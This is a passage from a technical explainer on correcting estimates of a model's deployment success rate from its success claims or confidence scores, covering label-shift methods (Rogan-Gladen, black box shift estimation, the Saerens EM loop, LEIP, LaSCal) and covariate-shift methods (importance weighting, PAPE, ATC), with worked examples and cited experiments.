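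| True class | Sorted as billing | Sorted as fault | Sorted as other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Fault | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 80% |

In deployment, the model sorts 48% of messages as billing, 28% as faults and 24% as other. With b, f and o for the true shares, each output gives one equation:

0.48 = 0.80b + 0.20f + 0.10o

0.28 = 0.10b + 0.70f + 0.10o

0.24 = 0.10b + 0.10f + 0.80o

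The solution is 50% billing, 30% faults and 20% other. In matrix form, the output shares are μ = Cq, where q holds the true class shares and each column of C holds the output rates for one true class. Solving for the class shares gives q = C⁻¹μ. With two classes, this is the same as the Rogan-Gladen correction.

The method of Lipton and colleagues requires three conditions. The first is label shift, and the second is that every class in deployment also appears in the source data, since nobody can measure how a model sorts messages of a kind it has never received. A developer whose tests produced no failures therefore has no false-claim rate to carry over to deployment.

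The third condition is that the matrix has an inverse, which generalises the requirement of a non-zero gap. It fails if the model sorts two classes in the same way. A less obvious failure occurs when one class produces the same outputs as a mix of two others. For example, if the model sorted "other" messages as billing 50% of the time, as faults 40% and as other 10%, then a hundred of them would produce the same outputs, on average, as fifty billing messages and fifty faults. In such cases, Lipton and colleagues suggest merging classes or using the classifier's probabilities instead of its decisions.

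Lipton and colleagues' error bound uses, in place of the gap, the smallest singular value of the matrix of joint frequencies (how often each output and each true class occur together in the source data). This value is zero when the matrix has no inverse. For a perfect classifier, it equals the share of the rarest class in the source data, so the correction is noisy if one class is scarce, even when every output is right. They therefore advise developers who can choose their labelled examples to make all classes equally common. In the claims example, 500 successes and 500 failures would have given a margin of ±4.1 points instead of ±5.4, provided that the extra failures were typical.

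The noise grows quickly as the number of classes increases. In *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, Kimura (2025) observes that each column of the matrix is often estimated from a few hundred examples at most, and that inverting the matrix can turn small fluctuations into large errors. In *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, Ziegler and Czyż (2023) note that some estimated shares may be negative. Both papers propose Bayesian versions that give a range of plausible shares, which stays wide for any two classes the outputs cannot separate.

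In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a judge that rates 1,000 papers on a six-point scale and tends to give middle ratings. With 200 labelled papers, the correction lowered the estimated number of "weak accepts" from 312 to 265, much closer to the true 250. For "weak rejects", it lowered the estimate from 322 to 280, barely closer to the true 300, and more than tripled the standard error.

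### From class shares to accuracy

When a model classifies items, an operator can estimate its accuracy without using its self-reports by first correcting the class shares. Suppose the model gets 90% of class 1 right and 60% of class 0, assigning the other 40% of class 0 to class 1. In the source data, 80% of items belong to class 1, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. In deployment, it assigns 55% of items to class 1. The corrected share of class 1 is (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 30%, so the accuracy is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%.

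If the model also makes success claims, the operator can't correct those under the same assumption, because label shift in the classes does not imply label shift in success, as with the pneumonia detector. The resulting error can be large. Let the model claim success at these rates, which stay the same in deployment:

| | Claims success when right | Claims success when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 95% | 80% |
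| Class 0 | 50% | 20% |

In the source data, six out of seven correct answers are in class 1, so the overall true-claim rate of 89% is close to the class-1 rate. In deployment, only 39% of correct answers are in class 1, and the true-claim rate drops to 68%. The false-claim rate falls from 50% to 26% in the same way. The model now claims success on 55% of items. An operator who corrects that figure with the old error rates gets a success rate of 12%, when the true rate is 69%.

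The model has not changed its behaviour within either class, so the operator could avoid the mistake by correcting the claims separately for each class, if the class of each item were known. It is more realistic to group items by something the operator can observe, such as ticket length. Edwards and colleagues state that when error rates differ by such a characteristic, they must be allowed to vary with it, and Lee and colleagues suggest separate confusion matrices for short and long responses. Splitting the data this way leaves fewer labelled failures in each group.

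For most agent work, such as fixing bugs, the only classes are success and failure, so the operator has to assume directly that the model claims success as often as it did before, both when it has succeeded and when it has failed.

### Evidence from language models as judges

Developers often report the share of responses that a language-model judge approves as if it were the true accuracy. Lee and colleagues applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to this share. They simulated a judge that approved 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones, and varied the true accuracy from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. Each simulation used 1,000 judged responses and 200 labelled ones (half correct, half incorrect), and they ran 10,000 simulations at each accuracy. The usual 95% interval around the raw approval rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's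 errors cancelled out. The Lang-Reiczigel interval around the corrected estimate contained it about 95% of the time at every accuracy, but the interval was fairly wide, at about ±10 points for a true accuracy of 50% according to the variance formula.

They then let the accuracy in the labelled data differ from that in the test data, and compared the correction with alternatives that carry over something else. The table works out what each method gives on average in their set-up when the labelled accuracy is 75% and the true test accuracy is 50%, and what it gives in the claims example:

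| What the method carries over | Simulated judge (truth: 50%) | Claims example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (raw share of claims) | 60% | 73% |
| The success rate | 75% | 80% |
| The average overstatement | 60% | 69% |
| The success rates with and without a claim | 66% | 73% |
| The true-claim and false-claim rates | 50% | 60% |

Only the last method stayed unbiased as the labelled accuracy varied. Lee and colleagues present this as robustness to distribution shift, but their simulation kept the judge's error rates fixed. If the success rates with and without a claim had stayed fixed instead, the fourth method would have been unbiased and the Rogan-Gladen correction would not. The third row is the estimator behind prediction-powered inference. That method normally uses labels from the same population as the unlabelled data, where this bias does not arise.

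The team tested the correction on real judgments from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They estimated how often each of six models won, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and the human votes as the truth. In each of 100 trials, they measured the judge's error rates on a random 10% of the comparisons and used them to correct its verdicts on the rest. The correction reduced the bias for all six models. The 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide and contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. Because the split was random, the error rates in the two parts differed only by chance, so the experiment tests the statistics but not the anchoring assumption.

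With so few labels, the correction can also make rankings worse. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, its raw verdicts put all six models in the right order in 86% of trials, and the corrected ones in only 46%. With 40% of the comparisons labelled, the corrected ranking was right more often than the raw one, 75% against 61%. The correction helped two weaker judges even with 10% labelled, raising the share of perfect rankings from 0% to 37% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 7% to 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

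Labels that would be used to measure a judge's error rates could instead be used to measure accuracy on the test data directly, without the judge. Lee and colleagues compared the two uses, assuming an unlimited supply of judged responses. If a judge is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect responses, measuring its error rates can be the better use only when it is right more than about 85% of the time. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, measuring error rates is better when the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark with easier comparisons, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

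The model in the claims example falls well short of this standard because its false-claim rate is 40%. Checking about 310 randomly chosen deployment tasks by hand would estimate the success rate as precisely as the 1,000 old labels and 10,000 reports together, without assuming that the error rates had stayed the same. The correction is useful mainly to an operator who already has the old labels and cannot get new ones.

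## Correcting graded confidence scores when only the share of successes has changed

To apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to confidence scores, an operator has to pick a cutoff and treat every score above it as a claim of success, which discards the difference between a score of 0.6 and one of 0.95. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) uses the scores as they are. Its method estimates the success rate in deployment and adjusts each score to fit that rate. It relies on label shift holding across the whole range of scores.

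Later papers call the method maximum likelihood label shift, SLD (after its inventors' initials) or EM (because it is a special case of the expectation-maximisation algorithm).

### A model with three levels of confidence

Suppose a model rates its confidence in each task as low, medium or high. In the source data it succeeded on 80% of tasks.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of successes with this rating | 10% | 30% | 60% |
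| Share of failures with this rating | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of all source tasks | 18% | 30% | 52% |
| Success rate at this rating, source data | 44% | 80% | 92% |
| Share of all deployment tasks | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The fourth row turns the ratings into calibrated scores. Of every 100 source tasks, 52 had a high rating and 48 of those succeeded, so a high rating gets a score of 92%. In deployment, high ratings are rarer and low ones more common, so the model probably succeeds less often. Averaging the old scores over the deployment tasks gives 74%. That is too high if successes have become rarer, because the chance of success for a highly rated task is then below 92%.

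### Reweighting a score to a different success rate

If the operator knew the new success rate, Bayes' rule would give the new meaning of each score. Write s for a score that is calibrated on the source data, π for the source success rate and θ for the new one. Then

new score = s(θ/π) / [ s(θ/π) + (1 − s)(1 − θ)/(1 − π) ].

If θ = 50%, successes are now 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as common as in the source data, and failures are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as common. The source data had 48 successes and 4 failures with a high rating, so the operator should now expect 30 successes and 10 failures. A high rating therefore means a 75% chance of success.

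The formula is simpler in odds, because it multiplies the odds of success by the same factor at every score, which keeps the scores in the same order. Here the factor is 1/4, so the odds go from 12:1 to 3:1 for high ratings, from 4:1 to 1:1 for medium ones, and from 4:5 to 1:5 for low ones.

### The loop

The operator doesn't know the new success rate, so Saerens and colleagues start from a guess and improve it:

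1. Take the source success rate as the trial rate.
2. Reweight the score of every deployment task to the trial rate.
3. Average the reweighted scores over all deployment tasks.
4. Make this average the new trial rate and go back to step 2, until the rate stops changing.

For the three-level model, this gives:

| Trial rate | Low | Medium | High | Average over deployment tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
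| 80.0% | 44% | 80% | 92% | 74.3% |
| 74.3% | 37% | 74% | 90% | 69.1% |
| 69.1% | 31% | 69% | 87% | 64.8% |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 50.0% | 17% | 50% | 75% | 50.0% |

The rate reaches 52.3% after ten rounds and about 50.2% after twenty, and it settles at 50%. This is the true rate if label shift holds, since equal numbers of successes and failures would produce exactly the observed ratings of 30%, 30% and 40%. In the last row, the corrected chance of success has dropped from 92% to 75% for "high" and from 44% to 17% for "low". The operator therefore recovers both the base rate and the calibration without checking any deployment tasks.

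The method converges slowly here because successes and failures often get the same rating. Near the end, each round removes only about a quarter of the remaining error. In an experiment by Saerens and colleagues with a classifier that separated the classes better, five rounds were always enough.

### What the loop maximises

Each round increases the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed deployment scores at a given success rate. For deployment tasks with reports r₁ to r_N, it multiplies the mixture equation over all tasks:

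L(θ) = ∏ [ θ f1(r_k) + (1 − θ) f0(r_k) ].

If the success rate were 80%, we would expect 18% of tasks to have a low rating, 30% a medium one and 52% a high one. Those shares fit the deployment data poorly. A rate of 50% fits the data perfectly, so no other rate can have a higher likelihood.

The loop never uses f1 and f0 directly. By Bayes' rule, each factor of the likelihood equals

(share of source tasks with report r) × [ θs/π + (1 − θ)(1 − s)/(1 − π) ].

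The first part doesn't depend on θ, so it doesn't affect which θ is best. The rest requires only the calibrated score and the source success rate. This is convenient when scores take thousands of different values and nobody could count how often each one occurs among successes and failures.

Saerens and colleagues warned that the loop might stop at a local maximum, although they never saw this happen. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the logarithm of the likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. The starting guess therefore doesn't matter, unless it is exactly 0% or 100%, which the loop can never leave.

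The operator can also use the likelihood to test whether the success rate has changed. The operator takes the logarithm of the likelihood at the estimated rate, subtracts its value at the source rate and doubles the difference. If the rate has not changed, the result follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 6.6 only 1% of the time. With 100 deployment tasks, rated low, medium and high in the proportions above, it would be 9.7. However, the test assumes label shift, and a model that had started giving lower ratings without any change in its success rate could produce the same result.

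### When the answer is unique

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a forerunner of Garg's work on predicting accuracy, shows that the estimate can converge on the true class shares as deployment data accumulate. This result requires three conditions besides label shift.

- Every class that can occur in deployment occurs in the source data, as black box shift estimation also requires.
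- The score distributions of the classes are *linearly independent*, which means that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. With only two outcomes, this just requires that successes and failures have different score distributions.
- The scores are fully calibrated on the source data. They need not be calibrated in deployment, where the loop corrects them.

The first two conditions make the success rate identifiable. The third ensures that the loop finds it.

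Garg and colleagues also prove that, for calibrated scores, linear independence holds exactly when the matrix of average scores by true class is invertible. The likelihood method therefore cannot help an operator whose scores carry no information about success, but it can help one who has chosen a useless cutoff. For example, with a cutoff of 0.5, an agent that always scores above 0.5 would seem to claim success every time, but its scores may still be higher when it succeeds.

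"Fully calibrated" has a stricter meaning when there are more than two classes. Among items with the same list of class probabilities, each class must occur as often as the list states. Garg and colleagues show that checking one class at a time isn't enough. Ordinary calibration suffices when the only classes are success and failure, because the probability of failure is one minus the probability of success, which leaves only one score to check.

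### Why the scores must be calibrated first

The method uses each score to infer how many times more likely a success is to receive that score than a failure is. If the scores are too extreme, the inferred ratios are too extreme as well, and the estimated success rate is biased even with unlimited data.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that always states the same confidence, g, in whichever of two classes it picks. The classes are equally common in the source data, and the classifier is right a share *a* of the time in each. If θ is the true share of one class in deployment, the error in the estimated share works out as

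(2θ − 1)(a − g) / (2g − 1).

Suppose the source success rate is 50%, and the classifier is right 80% of the time but always states 90% confidence. When the true share of successes is 70%, the estimate is 65%, and when the true share is 90%, the estimate is 80%. Because the classifier is overconfident, a smaller shift than the real one is enough to explain its scores, so the estimate stays too close to the source rate. The error is proportional to the size of the shift.

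A one-sided bias causes larger errors. Suppose the three-level model reports odds of success that are three times too high at every level, giving scores of 71%, 92% and 97% where the source success rates are 44%, 80% and 92%. If the operator puts these scores into the formula with π = 80%, the trial rate rises to 100%, although the true rate in deployment is 50%. It would also rise to 100% on the source data, where the true rate is 80%.

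Alexandari and colleagues proposed two remedies. One is to set π to the average score on the source data instead of the labelled share of successes. They prove that only this choice keeps the loop at its starting value when nothing has shifted. In the example, the average score is 91%, and the estimate for deployment falls from 100% to 63%, which is still 13 points too high.

The other remedy is to correct the scores on the source data before starting the loop. A common way to do this is temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. But it can never move a score across 50%, so it can't turn the reported 71% into 44%. *Bias-corrected temperature scaling* also adds a constant for each class. For success and failure it reduces to an older method called Platt scaling:

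new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b,

where a and b are the values that best fit the labelled source data. In the example, a = 1 and b = −1.1 (the logarithm of 1/3) restore the right scores, and the loop then returns 50%.

The choice of calibration made a large difference in experiments by Alexandari and colleagues. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and drew new class shares at random for the test set. The table gives the median squared error (in thousandths) in the estimated ratio of each class's new share to its old one, for the most severe shifts, with 8,000 labelled and 8,000 unlabelled images. Matrix inversion here means the version of black box shift estimation that uses average scores.

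| Calibration on the source data | Saerens method | Matrix inversion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.22 | 1.04 |

Without calibration, the Saerens method was almost nine times worse than matrix inversion, but with bias correction it was nearly five times better. Matrix inversion, which doesn't need calibrated scores, did about equally well in all three cases.

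In *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani tested the method with several kinds of classifier and many degrees of shift. It improved the estimates only when there were very few classes and the classifier was calibrated. Otherwise it often failed to converge and made the estimates worse. An operator who distinguishes only success from failure has just two classes, but the classifier still needs to be calibrated.

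### When simple matrix inversion does as well

In the three-level example, matrix inversion gives the same estimate. If only a high rating counts as a claim of success, the true-claim rate is 60%, the false-claim rate is 20% and the share of claims in deployment is 40%, so the corrected rate is (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 50%. Counting medium ratings as claims too gives (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), which is also 50%.

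The likelihood method is more precise because it uses all three confidence levels. With 10,000 deployment tasks and exactly known source rates, its 95% margin is ±2.0 points, compared with ±2.4 if only high ratings count as claims. An operator who counted only high ratings would need 40% more deployment tasks to reach the same precision. The gain is modest, and it is smaller still if most of the uncertainty comes from a small number of labelled failures, as it did in the claims example.

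Garg and colleagues confirmed that the advantage comes from the finer scores, not from using maximum likelihood. When they applied maximum likelihood to a classifier's decisions alone, the error was about the same as with matrix inversion. With the full, calibrated scores, the squared error was two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

The original comparison by Saerens and colleagues probably exaggerates the difference between their method and matrix inversion. They trained a neural network on 500 cases from each of two artificial classes, then tested it on sets of 1,000 in which the first class's share ranged from 10% to 90%. When the true share was 10%, their method estimated 14.7% on average and matrix inversion 18.1%. When it was 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. But they measured the matrix's error rates on the training data, where a network usually makes fewer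 mistakes than on new cases. A classifier that is right 90% of the time on both classes, roughly the accuracy of this one, would assign 18% of cases to the first class when the true share is 10%, so matrix inversion seems to have corrected almost nothing. Using error rates from held-out data would have made the comparison fairer.

The size of the shift also matters. With mild shifts on CIFAR-10 and bias-corrected scores, Alexandari and colleagues found almost no difference between the methods (0.47 against 0.48 thousandths). On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a regularised form of matrix inversion even did slightly better under mild shifts with the largest samples. The regularisation keeps the estimated shares closer to the source shares.

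### Updating the rate one item at a time

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, replace the repeated averaging with a running count. Their method, LEIP, first accepts the classifier's most confident predictions as correct and counts their classes. It then goes through the remaining items from most to least confident. For each item, it reweights the scores to the current class shares, assigns the most likely class and updates the count. At the end, it reweights all items to the final shares and counts the classes again.

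Zhang and colleagues compared LEIP with the Saerens method and regularised matrix inversion on CIFAR-10. For each setting, they drew 50 sets of class shares. The errors below are mean squared errors in thousandths for the most severe shifts, in which a few classes typically make up nearly the whole test set. The number of labelled images is in brackets.

| Calibration on the source data | LEIP | Saerens method | Matrix inversion |
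|---|---|---|---|
| None (4,000) | 9.41 | 10.4 | 2.60 |
| Temperature scaling (4,000) | 5.39 | 6.04 | 2.70 |
| Bias-corrected (2,500) | 2.07 | 3.16 | 4.66 |
| Bias-corrected (4,000) | 2.39 | 2.81 | 2.78 |

With bias-corrected scores, LEIP had the lowest error at every sample size and degree of shift tested. The Saerens method's advantage over matrix inversion, however, disappeared once 4,000 labelled images were available. Zhang and colleagues conclude that matrix inversion is best when the scores are uncalibrated or have had only temperature scaling. Their results consistently support this for the most severe shifts, but LEIP often did better with such scores when the shift was milder.

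LEIP relies on the most confident predictions being almost all correct, which is reasonable for a good image classifier but not for a model like the one in the three-level example. It accepts the most confident predictions, and the share it accepts equals the classifier's accuracy on its worst class. If a rating with at least a 50% chance of success counts as a prediction of success, the example model recognises 90% of successes but only 50% of failures, so LEIP accepts the most confident half of the deployment tasks. That half contains all the tasks rated high and some rated medium, and LEIP counts them all as successes. The running success rate is then 100%, and reweighting to that rate makes LEIP count every remaining task as a success, so the final estimate is 100% instead of 50%. The Saerens method avoids this because it counts a task with a 75% chance of success as three quarters of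 a success.

### Estimating the calibration error without labels

An operator may also want to know how far off the existing scores are in deployment. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, in *LaSCal*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, estimate this under label shift. They first estimate the ratio ω of the new success rate to the old one with an existing method, usually regularised matrix inversion. The success rate among deployment tasks with a given score is then

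ω × (share of source tasks that succeeded with this score) / (share of deployment tasks with this score).

In the three-level example, ω is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. For high ratings, the formula gives 0.625 × 48% / 40% = 75%, the same result as the Saerens method. The old scores of 44%, 80% and 92% are therefore too high by 28, 30 and 17 points. The average calibration error over the deployment tasks is 24 points.

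Popordanoska and colleagues tested the estimate on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes in which a classifier looks for tumours. The source data had five healthy images for every one with a tumour, and they varied the deployment data from that same ratio to four tumour images for every healthy one. The estimate stayed close to the calibration error calculated from the true labels, although it became more variable as the shift grew. It was too high with only 1,000 images in each set, and they suggest that about 4,000 are needed for an accurate estimate. Because they created the shift by resampling images of each class, the label shift assumption was guaranteed to hold, so the test shows how accurate the estimator is with limited data but doesn't cover cases where the assumption is wrong.

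LaSCal also uses the estimate to recalibrate the classifier, by choosing the temperature that minimises the estimated error on the deployment data. It was tested on four image and text datasets. On two of them, its average calibration error was lower than that of the bias-corrected method of Alexandari and colleagues, and on the other two it was slightly higher. The largest improvement was on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, where the error fell from 26.4 to 5.9 on the paper's scale.

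However, temperature scaling is the wrong correction when the only classes are success and failure, because a change in the success rate adds the same amount to the log-odds of every score, while temperature scaling divides them by a constant. In the three-level example, the best temperature would only reduce the average error from 24 points to about 14, whereas reweighting the scores with the estimated success rate would remove it completely. Popordanoska and colleagues chose temperature scaling partly because it never changes the predicted class, but an operator who wants to know how likely each task is to have succeeded doesn't need that property.

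Similar weights can restore guarantees for numerical predictions. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift*, simulated intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Under the largest shift in the distribution of true values, intervals based on unweighted source data contained the true value only 83.9% of the time. Weighting the source data by how much more or less common each value had become brought the figure back to 90%. The simulation assumed the size of the shift was known, but an operator would have to estimate it first.

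### When the assumption is slightly wrong

Label shift will rarely hold exactly. A few deployment tasks may be of a kind that never appeared in testing, and the model may rate them in unusual ways. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves that a small number of such tasks can do only limited harm to the maximum likelihood estimate. Suppose a share λ of the deployment data comes from some other source, with any distribution of scores whatever, and the rest satisfies label shift. If the scores come from the ideal classifier for the source data, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

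C × (error)² ≤ λ + [ k log(n/k) + ξ ] / n.

Here n is the number of deployment tasks, k is the number of classes, and C is a constant that is smaller when the classes have similar scores. The error is the sum of the absolute errors in the class shares. The second term on the right shrinks as data accumulate, but λ does not. The same bound holds if a share λ of the tasks are individual outliers.

The bound applies to the square of the error, so in the worst case the error could grow with the square root of λ. Reducing the share of unusual tasks from 4% to 1% would then only halve the error. The actual effect can be milder. In the three-level example, if 5% of the deployment tasks are of a new kind that the model always rates high, high ratings rise from 40% to 43%, low and medium ratings fall to 28.5% each, and the estimated success rate rises from 50% to 55%. Matrix inversion gives 57.5%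 if only high ratings count as claims and 54% if medium ratings count too, so neither method is clearly more robust in this case.

Lecestre regards the result as theoretical support for Saerens and colleagues' finding that their method is robust, but it cannot give an operator an error margin. One of the constants in the proof is 2.1 million, so for 10,000 tasks the guarantee allows an error larger than the maximum possible. The guarantee also treats λ as known, and an operator cannot determine λ from the deployment scores. In the example with the new tasks, a success rate of 55% predicts ratings of 28%, 30% and 42%, so close to the observed 28.5%, 28.5% and 43% that a few hundred tasks would not reveal the difference.

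## Carrying over the meaning of each confidence level instead

The corrections so far assume that a model still reports as it used to, both when it succeeds and when it fails. An operator could instead assume that each report still means what it used to mean. In the claims example, the model had succeeded on 90.5% of the source tasks where it claimed success and on 25% of the others. If both percentages still hold, the share of claims fell from 84% to 73% only because the mix of tasks changed, and the success rate in deployment is

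0.73 × 90.5% + 0.27 × 25% = 72.8%.

Under label shift, the same reports gave 60%.

For graded scores, let s(r) be the success rate of source tasks with report r. The operator doesn't know the success rates at each report in deployment, so they average the old ones:

θ = average of s(r) over the deployment tasks.

For the three-level model, this average is 74.3%, the same as the first-round result of Saerens and colleagues' loop. The loop then lowers the scores until its estimate reaches 50%, although under the rival assumption the scores are already right.

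*Importance weighting* gives the same estimate from the source outcomes. It weights each source task by the share of deployment tasks with the same report, divided by the share of source tasks with that report. Tasks with a claim get a weight of 0.73/0.84 = 0.87, and tasks without one get 0.27/0.16 = 1.69. The 1,000 source tasks then contain 760 × 0.87 + 40 × 1.69 = 728 weighted successes.

### Same data, two answers

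Label shift also amounts to reweighting the source tasks, but by outcome. In the claims example, each success gets a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 and each failure a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2. Scaled up to 10,000 deployment tasks, the two sets of weights give:

| | Source tasks | Deployment, weighted by report | Deployment, weighted by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed, succeeded | 760 | 6,605 | 5,700 |
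| Claimed, failed | 80 | 695 | 1,600 |
| Not claimed, succeeded | 40 | 675 | 300 |
| Not claimed, failed | 120 | 2,025 | 2,400 |

Both columns contain 7,300 claims, so the deployment reports fit both equally well.

Example 1 in Garg and colleagues' work on predicting accuracy is a general form of this conflict. Each input is a number, and the inputs of each class follow a bell curve, with the same width but a different center. Class 0 makes up a share α of the source data. In deployment, the inputs follow a mixture of the same two curves, but class 0's curve has a share β. If this is label shift, class 0 has become β/α times as common, and a classifier's new error rate can be calculated by weighting its source errors by class. If it is covariate shift, the weight of each error depends on how much more common its input has become.

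There is a simple relation between the two estimated success rates. Suppose the deployment reports look like a mixture of the old reports from successes and failures, with a share θ of successes. Label shift gives θ. Averaging the old scores gives

π + κ(θ − π),

where π is the source success rate and κ is the average calibrated score of source successes minus that of source failures. In the claims example, those averages are 87% and 51%, so κ is 0.36. Label shift puts the drop in the success rate at 20 points, and the rival assumption puts it at 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 points. For the three-level model, κ is only 0.19, and the drops are 30 and 5.7 points. The two answers agree if the reports are perfect, because κ is then 1. If the reports carry no information, κ is 0, and averaging the old scores returns the old success rate whatever happens in deployment.

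Averaging also looks more precise. With the sample sizes of the claims example, its 95% margin is ±2.4 points, compared with ±5.4 for the Rogan-Gladen correction, and the two intervals don't overlap. But these margins reflect only sampling error, so the narrower one gives an operator no reason to think that averaging's assumption is the true one.

### Why calibration on average is not enough

If label shift holds for the inputs, it also holds for any report that depends only on the input. This isn't true of covariate shift, because the chance of success at a given score can change even when the chance of success on every kind of task stays the same.

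Suppose the 1,000 source tasks in the claims example consisted of 800 short ones and 200 long ones:

| | Success rate | Claims when it succeeded | Claims when it failed | Share of source tasks | Share of deployment tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 90% | 95% | 25% | 80% | 30% |
| Long tasks | 40% | 91% | 50% | 20% | 70% |

These rates give the same totals as before, including claims of success on 84% of tasks in testing and 73% in deployment. But the true success rate in deployment is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%. A claim of success used to be right 90% of the time and is now right 70% of the time, because more of the claims concern long tasks. Averaging the old scores gives 72.8%, which is 18 points too high. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 60%, which is also too high, so the true rate need not lie between the two estimates. The correction is too high because the model is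 more likely to miss its failures on long tasks.

Garg and colleagues point out that weighting can use a summary of the input instead of the whole input if the summary contains everything in the input that helps predict the outcome. A confidence score would meet this condition if all tasks with the same score had the same chance of success, but here that chance also depends on task length.

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, express the requirement using *multicalibration*, a concept from research on fairness. Ordinary calibration requires errors to cancel out among all tasks with the same score, and multicalibration adds that they must still cancel out when the tasks are reweighted, for every set of weights in some collection. If that collection includes the true ratio of deployment to source frequencies, the scores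 remain calibrated in deployment.

A model that stays calibrated under every plausible reweighting is hard to build. Białek and colleagues instead look at the deployment data and recalibrate for the shift that has taken place. Their method, probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE), has four steps, shown here with task length as the only input:

1. Pool the source and deployment inputs, and train a classifier to tell which set each one came from.
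2. Turn the classifier's output into a weight for each source task. Short tasks get 0.30/0.80 = 0.375, and long tasks get 0.70/0.20 = 3.5.
3. Work out the weighted success rate at each score. It is 70% for tasks with a claim and 14% for tasks without one.
4. Average these new scores over the deployment tasks, which gives 55%.

An earlier method by the same group, confidence-based performance estimation, doesn't use the weights and would give 72.8%. Białek and colleagues prove that, when estimating accuracy, the method's error is never larger than the average calibration error that remains in deployment.

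The researchers tested PAPE on US census data, with tasks such as predicting whether a person has a high income. They trained classifiers on 2015 data, used 2016 data as the source data, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. After exclusions, 959 combinations of dataset and model and more than 36,000 batches remained. The table gives the average error in units of the standard error, which is the typical random variation of accuracy in a batch of that size.

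| Method | Error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Assume accuracy has not changed | 1.62 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 |
| Calibrated scores, unweighted | 1.08 |
| Importance weighting of source outcomes | 1.04 |
| PAPE | 0.97 |

Even if the true accuracy never changed, random variation would produce an error of about 0.8 in the first row, so PAPE had little left to improve. Most of the gain came from using calibrated scores, and the weights added less, perhaps because populations change slowly over two years.

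### Inputs that the source data do not cover

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, list the conditions under which source outcomes can substitute for deployment outcomes. They require covariate shift, which they note is not directly testable, and a fixed limit on how many times as common any input can be in deployment as in the source data. A deployment input that never occurred in the source data violates this limit because its weight would be infinite.

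If 20% of deployment tickets concern a programming language that never came up in testing, the success rate on those tickets could be anything from 0% to 100%. Even if the success rate on all other tickets is known exactly, the overall rate could fall anywhere in a 20-point range. Inputs that were rare in testing are nearly as bad. If the language made up 10 of the 1,000 source tasks but makes up 40% of deployment tickets, each of those ten tasks has a weight of 40, and changing the outcome of one moves the estimate by 4 points.

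Ulichney and Coston also allow for source data where someone chose which outcomes to check, as doctors choose which patients to test. If a developer checked half of the long tasks and a tenth of the short ones, each checked long task must count twice and each checked short one ten times. This works only if the choice depended on recorded features of the task. It fails if reviewers checked tasks because the results looked suspicious but didn't record why.

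Coding tickets are harder to weight than census records. Białek and colleagues say their method works best with few input variables, since both the weights and the recalibration need more source data as the number of variables grows. An operator could weight tickets by length, language and customer, but not by everything that makes a ticket difficult.

### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, carries over a cutoff instead of the success rate at each score:

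1. Give each source item a score, such as the classifier's highest class probability.
2. Find the cutoff at which the share of source items below it equals the classifier's error rate.
3. In deployment, take the share of items above the same cutoff as the accuracy.

On source tasks, the three-level model fails 20% of the time and gives a low rating 18% of the time, so the cutoff has to fall just inside the medium ratings, with one in fifteen of them below it. In deployment, 30% of ratings are low and 30% are medium, so 32% of tasks fall below the cutoff and the estimated success rate is 68%. This is the third estimate from the same data, after 50% and 74.3%.

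The cutoff works on the source data because two kinds of mistake cancel out. Of every 100 source tasks, 9.6 fail with a score above the cutoff and 9.6 succeed with a score below it. ATC is right in deployment if those two numbers are still equal, whatever else has changed. Under label shift with a success rate of 50%, 24 tasks would fail above the cutoff and 6 would succeed below it, so the estimate would be 18 points too high.

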